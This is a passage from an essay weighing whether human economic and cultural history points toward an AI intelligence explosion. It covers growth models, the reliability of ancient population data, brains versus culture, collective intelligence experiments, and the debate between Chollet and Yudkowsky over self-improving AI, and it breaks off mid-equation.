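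In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided two million years of world output into hunting, farming and industry, and argued that output doubles at a steady pace within each mode. His doubling times are about 250,000 years for hunting, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one took over, and each new mode grew very roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. In his fit, farming replaced hunting but industry worked alongside farming, which made the Industrial Revolution the smoother of the two transitions.

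If the pattern continues, another mode is due. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an announcement to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) put its doubling time between one month and four years and thought it might arrive within about 50 years. According to the abstract of the later paper, it might arrive within the next century and have a doubling time of days. He described the evidence as weak, and the difference between the two forecasts shows why. History has only two transitions between his modes, and a small change in how one measures them greatly changes the predicted speed of the next mode.

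In 2020, David Roodman of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tried to fit a single model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He puts output at $1.6 billion at the start of that period, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, and at $73.6 trillion at the end. In his model, the growth rate can rise with output, as in a hyperbolic model, but random shocks also push output up and down, and a shock such as the Black Death affects all later output. The economy takes off before 3000 BC in one of his simulated histories and still hasn't taken off by AD 5000 in others.

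Roodman explains the acceleration with an economy that invests in everything it uses, including technology. Suppose it starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. Investment also quadruples, adding four units to each input in the next generation. Each input therefore rises from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation. Growth doesn't accelerate this way in Robert Solow's standard model because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of how much anyone invests in it.

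Roodman's fitted model made infinite output nearly certain, though he had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible. Starting from 2019, the median date on which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The underlying curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require the world economy to grow by about 11% a year from 2019. At the roughly 3% a year it has been growing, it would reach about $125 trillion by 2037.

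Roodman also checked each part of history against a model fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of his simulations. Those dates fall within the long nineteenth century, which Shalizi identified as the singularity. The four most recent observations, all since 1990, were low. Growth was therefore faster than the model predicted in the nineteenth century and has been slower and steadier in recent decades.

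Three high results in a row are evidence for a real break in the nineteenth century, and they support Hanson's phases. But phases are easier to fit, because each one has its own growth rate and starting point, and Hanson's curves don't explain why a new phase begins. Kremer and Roodman do propose a mechanism. The choice matters less for predicting the future than it might seem, because a smooth hyperbola and a series of phases, each a hundred times faster than the last, both lead to an explosion.

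### How good are the ancient numbers?

Both readings depend on knowing roughly how many people were alive in 5000 BC. Most of the numbers come from one book, the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They jokingly admitted that they had occasionally made numbers up.

Kremer used McEvedy and Jones's population estimates for the period from 10,000 BC to 1900. The economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's population series with income estimates to produce a history of world output. Hanson (2000) explains that, for the period before good income data, DeLong estimated income from population growth, using a relation that seems to have held from about 1850 to 1950. Hanson then fitted his phases to DeLong's series. Angus Maddison's widely used income history also relies heavily on McEvedy and Jones before 1500, according to *How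 have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*. Agreement between these four studies is therefore much less reassuring than agreement between four independent sets of evidence would be.

Estimates of past populations are very uncertain. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post on the ancient history blog Book and Sword, reports that serious estimates differ by a factor of three for the Roman Empire under Augustus and by a factor of twenty for the Americas in 1492. The post also warns that if the compilers of a world history assume that population grows exponentially and choose their numbers to match, nobody can use those numbers to show that it did.

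Kremer considered a version of this worry, and his answer is fairly good. He argued that growth was faster than exponential, so compilers who filled gaps with exponential curves would have made his pattern harder to find. He thought that if McEvedy and Jones had any theory in mind, it was that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off, which also differs from his theory. But McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population's size from their view of how its economy was doing. Errors from this method are not random, and it is hard to tell which way they bias the result.

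The most thorough criticism is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He concluded that most estimates of growth before modern times do not clearly show a hyperbolic pattern, and that the best-grounded ones are at least weak evidence against it. When he fitted the growth equation to population from 10,000 BC onwards, b was not reliably above zero until he included data up to about 1750. He also found that Kremer's model may not predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data. The model probably overstates the role of invention, since early farmers also grew more food by clearing land and spreading existing crops. Garfinkel thought people were in "a state of significant ignorance" about growth before modern times.

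Roodman replied that Garfinkel had put too much effort into testing whether b equals one. Any b above zero leads to infinity if the formula holds for long enough, and Roodman's own estimate for output is about 0.55. Garfinkel accepted that whether b is above zero was the more important question. His results don't settle it, because with data up to 1700 his range for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both plain exponential growth and hyperbolic growth that would be quite fast by historical standards, so his failure to find acceleration in poor data doesn't show that there was none.

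Another reply is that growth must have been slower before the year 1 than after it, even if the early figures are badly wrong. In Kremer's table, population rises from 170 million in the year 1 to 610 million in 1700, a factor of 3.6. If it had grown at that rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased about 1,800-fold, and fewer than 100,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BC, compared with the usual estimate of 4 million.

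But this argument works only if the population figure for the year 1 is about right. If 300 million people were alive then, which is within the range that demographers have proposed, the population only doubled by 1700. At that pace, it would have grown 65-fold over the 10,000 years before the year 1, which is close to the 75-fold increase from 4 million to 300 million. Growth would then not have accelerated between early farming and 1700. Whether those eleven thousand years fit Kremer's curve or Hanson's farming phase therefore depends on a doubtful estimate for a single year.

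Under any plausible correction to the data, farmers multiplied far faster than hunters, and industrial societies grew far faster than farming ones. Growth has therefore accelerated at least twice, but we cannot tell from the ancient data whether it was also accelerating in between.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Kremer's fuller model predicts such a fall. In the simple version, people multiply immediately whenever technology improves, so income never rises for long. But a population can only grow so fast, and once technology improves faster than that, income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, the extra income leads to more surviving children. At high incomes, parents tend to have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because education is expensive, so population growth slows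 as people become rich.

That makes the recent slowdown different from earlier ones. In Kremer's table, world population shrank in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, and stood still between 1600 and 1650, during the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty. In a 2023 interview on *whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, the historian Ian Morris describes a rising trend with repeated collapses, in which each peak is higher than the earlier ones. But while a population that loses people to plague can grow back because it has land to spare, there is no similar reason to expect couples who chose to have two children to go back to having six.

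The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) concludes in *1960* that the singularity was "cancelled" around that year. Until then, more output had supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more output. When richer people stopped having larger families, more output no longer led to more people. Societies instead put a larger share of the people they already had into research, but that share can't exceed 100%, and in practice it will stop rising well below that.

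Each researcher also contributed less to growth over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them, adjusted for pay. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. By this measure, a constant number of researchers would have produced slower and slower growth.

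This may seem to contradict Kremer's account, in which technology grew faster and faster, but both can be true. Kremer also considered a more general equation, which he took from Jones:

growth rate of technology = g·p^ψ / A^(1−φ)

Here ψ measures how much extra people help, and φ measures how much earlier discoveries help with later ones. When φ is below one, the denominator rises as technology improves, so each further 1% improvement takes more people. Kremer found that φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5 would fit both halves of the record. While population responds to technology in Malthus's way, these values make population grow hyperbolically, because it rises fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty. When population grows at a steady 1% a year for other reasons, the same values give steady technological progress of 2% a year. If population growth halves, the rate of progress eventually halves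 too. If population stops growing, progress continues, but its percentage rate falls towards zero.

So one equation can produce an explosion, steady growth or a gradual slowdown, depending on how the number of researchers changes. The particular values are rough, because Kremer chose them to match only two facts. But the general point helps explain why growth could accelerate for thousands of years and then stop accelerating without anyone running out of things to discover.

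Output growth has slowed less than population growth. Tom Davidson, in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* (2021), describes economic growth as roughly constant since 1900 after a long rise. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), put the current growth of total research effort at less than 5% a year. That is enough to keep technology improving, but these figures don't resemble the run-up to an explosion in 2047. Roodman is reluctant to call the slowdown permanent, because earlier pauses ended in bursts of innovation. If this one ends, it will probably be because something other than population growth supplies the researchers, most obviously machines.

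### Which singularity?

The record doesn't support a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. A hyperbolic formula fits parts of the past fairly well, but population stopped following the curve decades before the date when the formula reaches infinity.

The evidence that these models predict badly is mixed. In Roodman's test, someone who fitted the model in 1700 would have found the output of 1820 surprising, but still within the range of the simulations. The 1960 formula did far worse. It was off by a factor of about 25 by the start of 2026, because it extended an acceleration that was about to end.

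Human growth easily fits the loose sense of an explosion, which is radical transformation. In Roodman's series, world output grew about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019. Most of that came from a roughly 1,900-fold increase in population. Output per person rose about 24-fold, with nearly all of that rise in the last two centuries.

Whether civilisation is an intelligence explosion is a slightly different question, and the answer depends on the period. Growth rates rose more than a thousandfold over the long record, which is incompatible with Chollet's view that progress has been roughly linear. Crivello is right that this record shows acceleration, but the percentage rate of growth has been flat or falling for the past half-century, which doesn't support his conclusion that people are living in a singularity now.

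## Does human power come from single minds or from groups?

Human brains have hardly changed since farming began, so the growth record can't show whether people became powerful because they have good brains or because there are so many of them. Chimpanzees allow a different comparison, because their brains differ from human ones.

### Chimpanzees and humans

A human brain has a little over three times the volume of a chimpanzee's. The two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, and their brains still have much the same parts. But humans are far more than three times as powerful. They have been to the moon, and chimpanzees survive in the wild only where humans leave them enough forest.

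The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), drew on this contrast in a 2015 talk. He compared Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned about 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Bostrom thinks the roughly 250,000 generations since their common ancestor were too few for evolution to have built complicated new machinery, so fairly minor changes must explain the step from broken branches to intercontinental missiles. Yudkowsky argues similarly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that natural selection worked on the brains of human ancestors for millions of years without meeting sharply diminishing returns, and that ability eventually grew far out of proportion to brain size. Both conclude that a machine somewhat better than a human brain might outstrip people as people outstripped apes.

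Vinding thinks this compares a single ape with a whole civilisation. In his view, culture made the difference, and the human brain mattered mainly because it made culture possible. Archaeology partly supports him. People with brains about as large as modern ones have existed for some 300,000 years. For about 96% of that time they were foragers, and there were probably never more than a few million of them. If a good brain were enough, it is hard to see why human power took so long to grow.

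But a chimpanzee who grows up inside human culture doesn't acquire it either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her beside their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and obey spoken commands but never said a word, while the boy began to copy her barks. Kanzi, a bonobo, did much better, correctly carrying out about 72% of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl on the same test. But only the girl went on to learn the rest of English.

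Brains and culture were therefore both necessary, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them. Forecasts about machines depend more on what happens when brains improve and culture already exists. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a good reason for caution in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or for passing on knowledge, so a small change in what it did select for could greatly increase those abilities. AI developers have been trying to build useful systems all along, so they are less likely to have missed such an easy improvement. This weakens the inference from apes to machines but doesn't refute it, because there may be other valuable abilities that neither evolution nor engineers have yet found.

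### What toddlers can do that apes can't

If Vinding is right about what the human brain contributes, young children should surpass apes at learning from others before they surpass them at anything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who had not yet been to school or learned to read. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what somebody meant by pointing.

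On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the two ape species between 33% and 36%.

A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the children had no overall advantage with physical objects. This is evidence against the idea that a larger brain simply supplies more general intelligence. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because most of the apes were older than the children. Humans also ran the social tests for all three species, and an ape might read another ape's gestures better.

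The result is also weaker evidence that human power comes from groups than it first appears. Social learning is an ability of each individual child, so the study did find a difference between individual brains. Human adults are also much better than adult chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and the experiment can't show whether this is because of what they have learned from others or because human brains take longer to mature.

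### Islands and toolkits

Cumulative culture is the build-up of knowledge and tools over generations. If it depends on how many people can learn from each other, larger populations should have better tools even when their members are no smarter. Islands are a convenient place to test this because the sea makes it fairly clear who belongs to which population.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the fishing and shellfishing tools that ten island societies used around the time of early European contact, and the working parts of each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley wrote in a newspaper column that a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a baited crab trap with a lever scored 16.

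| Society | Population | Types of tool | Average parts per tool | Contact with other islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | 13 | 3.2 | Low |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | 22 | 4.7 | Low |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | 24 | 4.0 | Low |
| Yap | 4,800 | 43 | 5.0 | High |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | 33 | 5.0 | High |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | 19 | 4.0 | High |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | 40 | 3.8 | High |
| Manus | 13,000 | 28 | 6.6 | Low |
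| Tonga | 17,500 | 55 | 5.4 | High |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | 71 | 6.6 | Low |

Larger populations clearly tended to have more types of tool, although the sample is only ten societies and the Trobriand Islanders had fewer types than Tikopia's smaller population of 1,500. The returns also diminish steeply. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many types of tool. Between those two extremes, each doubling of population goes with roughly a quarter more types.

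Mark Collard and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*. Across 40 small societies that farmed or herded, population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts.

### Did the Tasmanians lose their technology?

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the Tasmanians lost skills after the sea isolated them, because too few people were left to keep those skills up. His model assumes that everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most of them do worse than the person they copied, but a few do better, and the next generation copies the best of those. Average skill then changes each generation by

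−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much the copies vary. Skill rises if N is large enough and falls if it is not. When α is seven times β, a population needs about 620 learners to keep a skill. When it is nine times β, it needs about 4,550. So an island with 4,000 people could go on improving at the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one.

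Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticised both the model and the history. Field studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, rather than from the most skilled person in the group. Simulations in which children copy only a parent, or copy whatever most people do, show no link between population size and skill. A population can also make up for a shortage of gifted learners by practising more.

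The bone point is the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up. They made it by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After they stopped, about 4,000 years ago, they still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence of a general decline.

They also looked for studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two of the eight they found supported population size. One was Kline and Boyd's, and the other was a study of food-producing societies that Collard co-wrote. Collard also co-wrote the best-known critique of the hypothesis.

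Kline and Boyd had already objected to two of the negative results, which came from societies on continents, where nobody had measured contact between neighbours. A small band that regularly meets others belongs to a pool of learners larger than the band itself. The objection is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because defenders can explain away a small group with a rich toolkit by pointing to its neighbours. Tasmania, the most famous example used to support the hypothesis, is one of the weaker ones. A 2023 paper, *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, describes the evidence as mixed and mentions that population size may matter more to food producers than to hunter-gatherers, which could reconcile the conflicting results.

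### Do larger groups learn better in the laboratory?

Experimenters can set group size, so they don't have to guess who was in contact with whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game. Students had 15 attempts and could learn from others in their group between attempts. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that improvements were more frequent in larger groups and spread quickly as members copied whatever worked.

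But a group of 16 has an advantage unrelated to culture. If 16 people each draw a net without looking at anyone else's, their best attempt will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 0.6 for the best of two. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and reported that larger groups did worse. Since two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same data, the experiment is not strong evidence for either.

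Later experiments have also had conflicting results. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people work on jigsaw puzzles in ten chains, with each generation starting from what the last had done. The number of pieces in place rose over the generations when people could see three half-finished puzzles, but not when they could see only one. Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) found the reverse with paper planes in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. Planes flew further over the generations when each person had one earlier plane to learn from, but not when they had two or four. Even with one plane to learn from, people improved about as much as those who practised alone.

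The two tasks may explain the difference. Someone can combine the sky from one jigsaw with the castle from another, but joining halves of two different planes doesn't make a better plane. Fay and colleagues suggest that looking at several planes may also have overloaded people's memory. Larger groups should then help most when people can combine parts of different solutions and see which parts work.

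Henrich worked on another group experiment, published at the same time as Derex's. In an article that History News Network excerpted, he said that for making fancy tools "it's better to be social than smart". None of these experiments really tests that comparison, because they varied the number of people but not how clever they were.

### How much do the members matter?

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained about 43% of the variation. This factor is the group version of the general factor behind IQ scores.

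This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the highest-scoring member (0.19), so each explained less than 4% of the variation. Its correlation with members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes was a little higher, at 0.26. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) got nearly the opposite result. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns had no effect. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis (2016) studied groups that communicated only through computers and found no general factor. But Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) found the factor again when they combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They concluded that how a group worked together predicted the factor better than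 its members' skill did. This was by far the largest check, though not a fully independent one, because Woolley co-wrote it.

The general factor therefore looks real but fragile, and its independence from individual intelligence is doubtful. Even Woolley's figures don't show that individual intelligence hardly matters, because her groups did short tasks that most adults can at least attempt. Five people who take turns well but know no mathematics could not prove a theorem in algebraic geometry.

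Studies of careers also show that individual ability matters at the frontier. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, has followed American children who scored in the top 1% on mathematics tests at around age 13. Decades later, those whose scores were in the top quarter of this group had earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter, even though they all had access to roughly the same culture.

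Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2010) studied the early deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. After a death, the scientist's co-authors produced 5% to 8% less work, adjusted for quality, and their output didn't recover. If good scientists were interchangeable, the co-authors would have found someone else to work with. But in a 2019 study of a larger set of deaths, Azoulay's team found that scientists who had never worked with the dead scientist then published about 8% more in that person's field. So an outstanding scientist can be hard for colleagues to replace and also keep other people's ideas out of the field.

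### Speed, numbers and quality

Both individual minds and groups matter, but that leaves open whether enough ordinary minds could equal one much better mind. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed a person. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

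At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom says, a mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours would be 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without sleep. Ten thousand people with the same four hours have the same total thinking time, but they usually can't get the same result, because some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, N people can finish it at most

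1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as one person. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel processors in 1967. With s at 5%, ten thousand people finish just under 20 times as fast, and ten million people do hardly any better. The fast mind has no such limit until it needs to wait for something outside itself, such as an experiment.

Bostrom expects collectives to do best on problems that divide into parts which people can solve and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger chain. He thinks a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that no loosely connected collective could, unless the collective first made itself cleverer. This is easy to believe, since no number of chimpanzees would produce a grammar book. It is harder to name a problem that a better mind could solve but no number of humans could, and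 Bostrom doesn't claim to have a list.

Small groups can beat their best members on some problems, but the advantage doesn't always grow as more people join. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) had students work out a secret code in which ten letters stood for the ten digits, using as few test equations as possible. Groups of three needed fewer attempts than the best of three people working alone. Groups of four and five also beat the best of four or five individuals, but they did no better than groups of three.

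### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each side had a day to choose each move, and the crowd played the move that got the most votes. Four strong young players advised the voters, and Irina Krush, aged 15, became the most influential. On the tenth move the voters followed her into a position that no one had studied. She and the regulars on a discussion board then analysed possible continuations for weeks.

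Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put as much effort into any other game, and he later admitted to reading the World's discussion board while he played.

The World team played far better than its average member. Most of the voters would have lost to Kasparov quickly, and voting alone would hardly have saved them, because weak players tend to prefer the same tempting mistake. They did well because they mostly let a few experts do the analysis. This arrangement sometimes broke down, as on move 58, when a communication problem kept Krush's recommendation off the site and the voters chose a different move.

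One player narrowly beat 50,000, but that player had learned from a century and a half of other people's chess. That was also only one game. In 2025 about 143,000 people on Chess.com drew with Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the world, in a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Chess is about as unfavourable to crowds as a problem can be, since each turn allows only one move and a single bad one can lose the game. A group that can compete with a top player at chess might do much better at work that divides easily.

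Modern chess programs are a clearer example of a system that human groups can't match. They beat every grandmaster, and few players would expect a committee of grandmasters to do better. The programs win partly by examining millions of positions a second and partly by judging those positions well, so it is hard to separate speed from quality of judgment, even in a game with exact rules.

### When would a machine beat a research field?

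Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence must outdo a decade of work by tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time, which is much harder than beating Kasparov at chess. For 30,000 experts, that means doing more than 300,000 person-years of work in a year or less. A group that large is about the size of a whole scientific field or a very large company.

Genewein and colleagues judge the human group in this contest by the best result it could achieve, whether that comes from all the experts or from the single best one. In a chess match, the human side could let Kasparov play. Adding people can therefore never lower the group's result, although it sometimes does in real committees.

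They also considered calling a system superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans helping, but they preferred the first definition. The second could set the bar much higher, because people working with good AI might keep improving its results for a long time. It might also suggest that humans would be obsolete, even though they would still have to decide which results were worth having.

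Their machine could be millions of copies of one system rather than a single mind, and copies can cooperate in ways people can't. A human expert has to put a discovery into words, and a colleague has to spend hours understanding them. Identical AI systems can exchange the numerical adjustments they made while learning, or start a new copy with all of an old one's memories. Much of the effort in a human organisation goes into passing knowledge between people, so an AI collective might beat a human one of the same size even if its members were no cleverer. But identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so having one copy check another's work adds little.

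### Debate inside one model

One model may be able to supply some of that disagreement by itself. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the *Science* essay's claims about internal debate, used 8,262 problems to compare models trained to reason at length with ordinary models built from the same base. Another AI system labelled the behaviours in their written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask itself a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch to another point of view. For QwQ-32B the gaps were 46 and 38 points. The comparison controlled for the length of the reasoning, so the gaps weren't just a result of the models writing more.

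To test whether the conversational style caused better answers, Kim and colleagues changed the internal activity of a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. They chose a pattern that is active when people express surprise in conversation, for example on the word "Oh!", and varied its strength while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

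The effect is large, but the researchers picked this pattern because they expected it to matter. Strengthening other conversational patterns chosen at random improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening random non-conversational ones. Strengthening the chosen pattern also made the model check its work more often and set more intermediate goals. Most of us would say that a person who mutters "oh, wait" and finds an arithmetic error is checking their own work, not that a society found the error.

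The number of "voices" in the reasoning is also a matter of interpretation. Kim and colleagues tested their AI judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It estimated the number of speakers well, and in debates between two people it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker. But those debates had separate speakers. When the judge finds five perspectives in a chemistry solution, there is no list of participants to check its answer against.

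Members of a real group pool things they learned separately, whereas the voices in a single model share one memory and one training history, so none of them can add facts that the others lack. The experiment is still good evidence that arguing with oneself helps. This counts slightly against the need for groups, because a single fast mind loses less by being alone if it can get some of the benefit of a discussion by imitating one.

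### Two million agents on one website

Moltbook is a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. Evans and colleagues mention it as an early glimpse of AI societies. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted problems there through accounts that looked like ordinary agents, and compared the replies with the answers single models gave alone.

The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, answered 15.7% correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 7.0%. Discussions on Moltbook reached the right answer 0.14% of the time, but 98.4% of the posts got no comments, so the overall score mostly reflects a lack of replies rather than poor collective reasoning.

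The 35 questions that did get comments are a fairer but very small test. The discussions produced correct answers to 8.6% of them, compared with 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Li and colleagues also gave the comments to nine models as hints, after removing any that stated an answer. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. Each question counts for 2.9 percentage points, so most of these changes involved only one or two questions. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

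Agents failed at easier tasks in the same way. In one, the facts needed for a primary-school arithmetic problem were spread over several comments, and 93 of 103 posts got no reply. The other ten got 12 attempted solutions, 11 of them correct. In another, agents only had to continue a count from the last number in the thread, but 50 such posts got just six correct replies.

Their definition counts a group as collectively intelligent only if it beats its best member without anyone having imposed an organisation on it. Few human groups would meet that standard. Fifty thousand chess players needed official advisers and a voting system to give Kasparov a hard game, and a stranger who posted exam questions on a human social network would mostly get silence and jokes too. The result is evidence against the idea that intelligence emerges once enough agents share a website, but not against Evans and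 colleagues' proposal to give agents fixed roles and institutions, because the agents on Moltbook had no common task and no reason to reply.

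## Would self-improving machines behave differently from self-improving societies?

Intel has spent decades using its own chips to design better ones, yet it has never left the rest of the economy behind. In 2014 the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam took this as a sign that self-improvement wouldn't lead to runaway growth in AI either. He counted Intel as a greater-than-human intelligence, as SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) noted. Intel is surely more intelligent than a single person, and its products speed up its own work.

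The Intel example is weaker than it looks, because chips do only part of the work of designing chips. Suppose computers and engineers each account for half the design time. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast computers would then only double the pace, and a better chip doesn't produce more engineers. Intel is therefore a poor model for AI that replaces human researchers, though a good one for AI that helps them.

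### Is progress linear?

Chollet drew a similar lesson from science as a whole. He thinks that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks, so progress ends up linear or S-shaped. In his estimation, physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and mathematics moves no faster now than it did in 1920, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he estimated that this number doubled roughly every 50 years between 1500 and 1900. He concluded that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate unless its computing power grew exponentially, and even then its progress might be only linear.

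Yudkowsky argued in his MIRI reply that world GDP clearly refutes the general claim. He said that people look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, since otherwise the economy would have stopped growing when it ran short of wheat in 1200.

The two men are partly talking about different scales. Ord (2026) uses chess ratings to illustrate the problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs have gained rating points at a fairly steady pace, so their progress looks linear. But a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so progress measured in odds has been exponential. Physics has no rating system, so "about as much progress" could mean adding the same amount or multiplying by the same factor.

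Whichever scale one uses, Chollet's argument that discoveries get harder is incomplete, because the pace of progress also depends on how much each discovery improves the researcher. Suppose each discovery takes twice as much research as the one before. If the number of scientists doubles every 50 years, they will make one discovery every 50 years, which is linear progress from exponentially growing resources. A machine that always thinks at the same speed would need twice as long for each discovery as for the last, and would soon make almost no progress. But if each discovery also doubles the machine's speed, discoveries come at a steady pace, and if each one triples its speed, they come faster and faster.

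### Brains that start from scratch

People have improved their tools while their brains stayed the same, and this is Yudkowsky's main reply to arguments from history. Chollet lists longer training and narrower specialities among the things that slow science. Yudkowsky replies that these are limits of human brains, which can't hold everything a field has learned. Every new scientist also has to start from nothing, whereas a program can be copied with its knowledge intact. It takes about 25 years to raise and train a physicist, and advances in physics haven't shortened that by much.

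He broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent science, though he also blames bureaucracy for the slow pace. To show that brains are a bottleneck, he imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that they would speed up progress about 50-fold, and that giving today's researchers computers that are 1,000 times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. Even if both guesses are wrong, it is hard to believe that the faster-thinking researchers wouldn't speed up progress at all.

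Yudkowsky also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go in three days by playing against itself. Human players had built up that knowledge over many generations, with books and teachers. But Go is unlike most research, because a computer can play millions of games without gathering data from the outside world, and the rules determine who won.

We have no precedent for better brains, which weakens the inference from Intel and from science but isn't evidence that self-improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion. A post from Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP (2018), argued that machine design may well have the same diminishing returns as chess, where adding computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. That casts doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

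### When does each doubling get faster?

Economists have a way of measuring how quickly the returns diminish. Let R be all the research that anyone has ever done on a piece of software, and let A be the software's quality, for example how much useful work it does on a given computer. Suppose that

A = R^r

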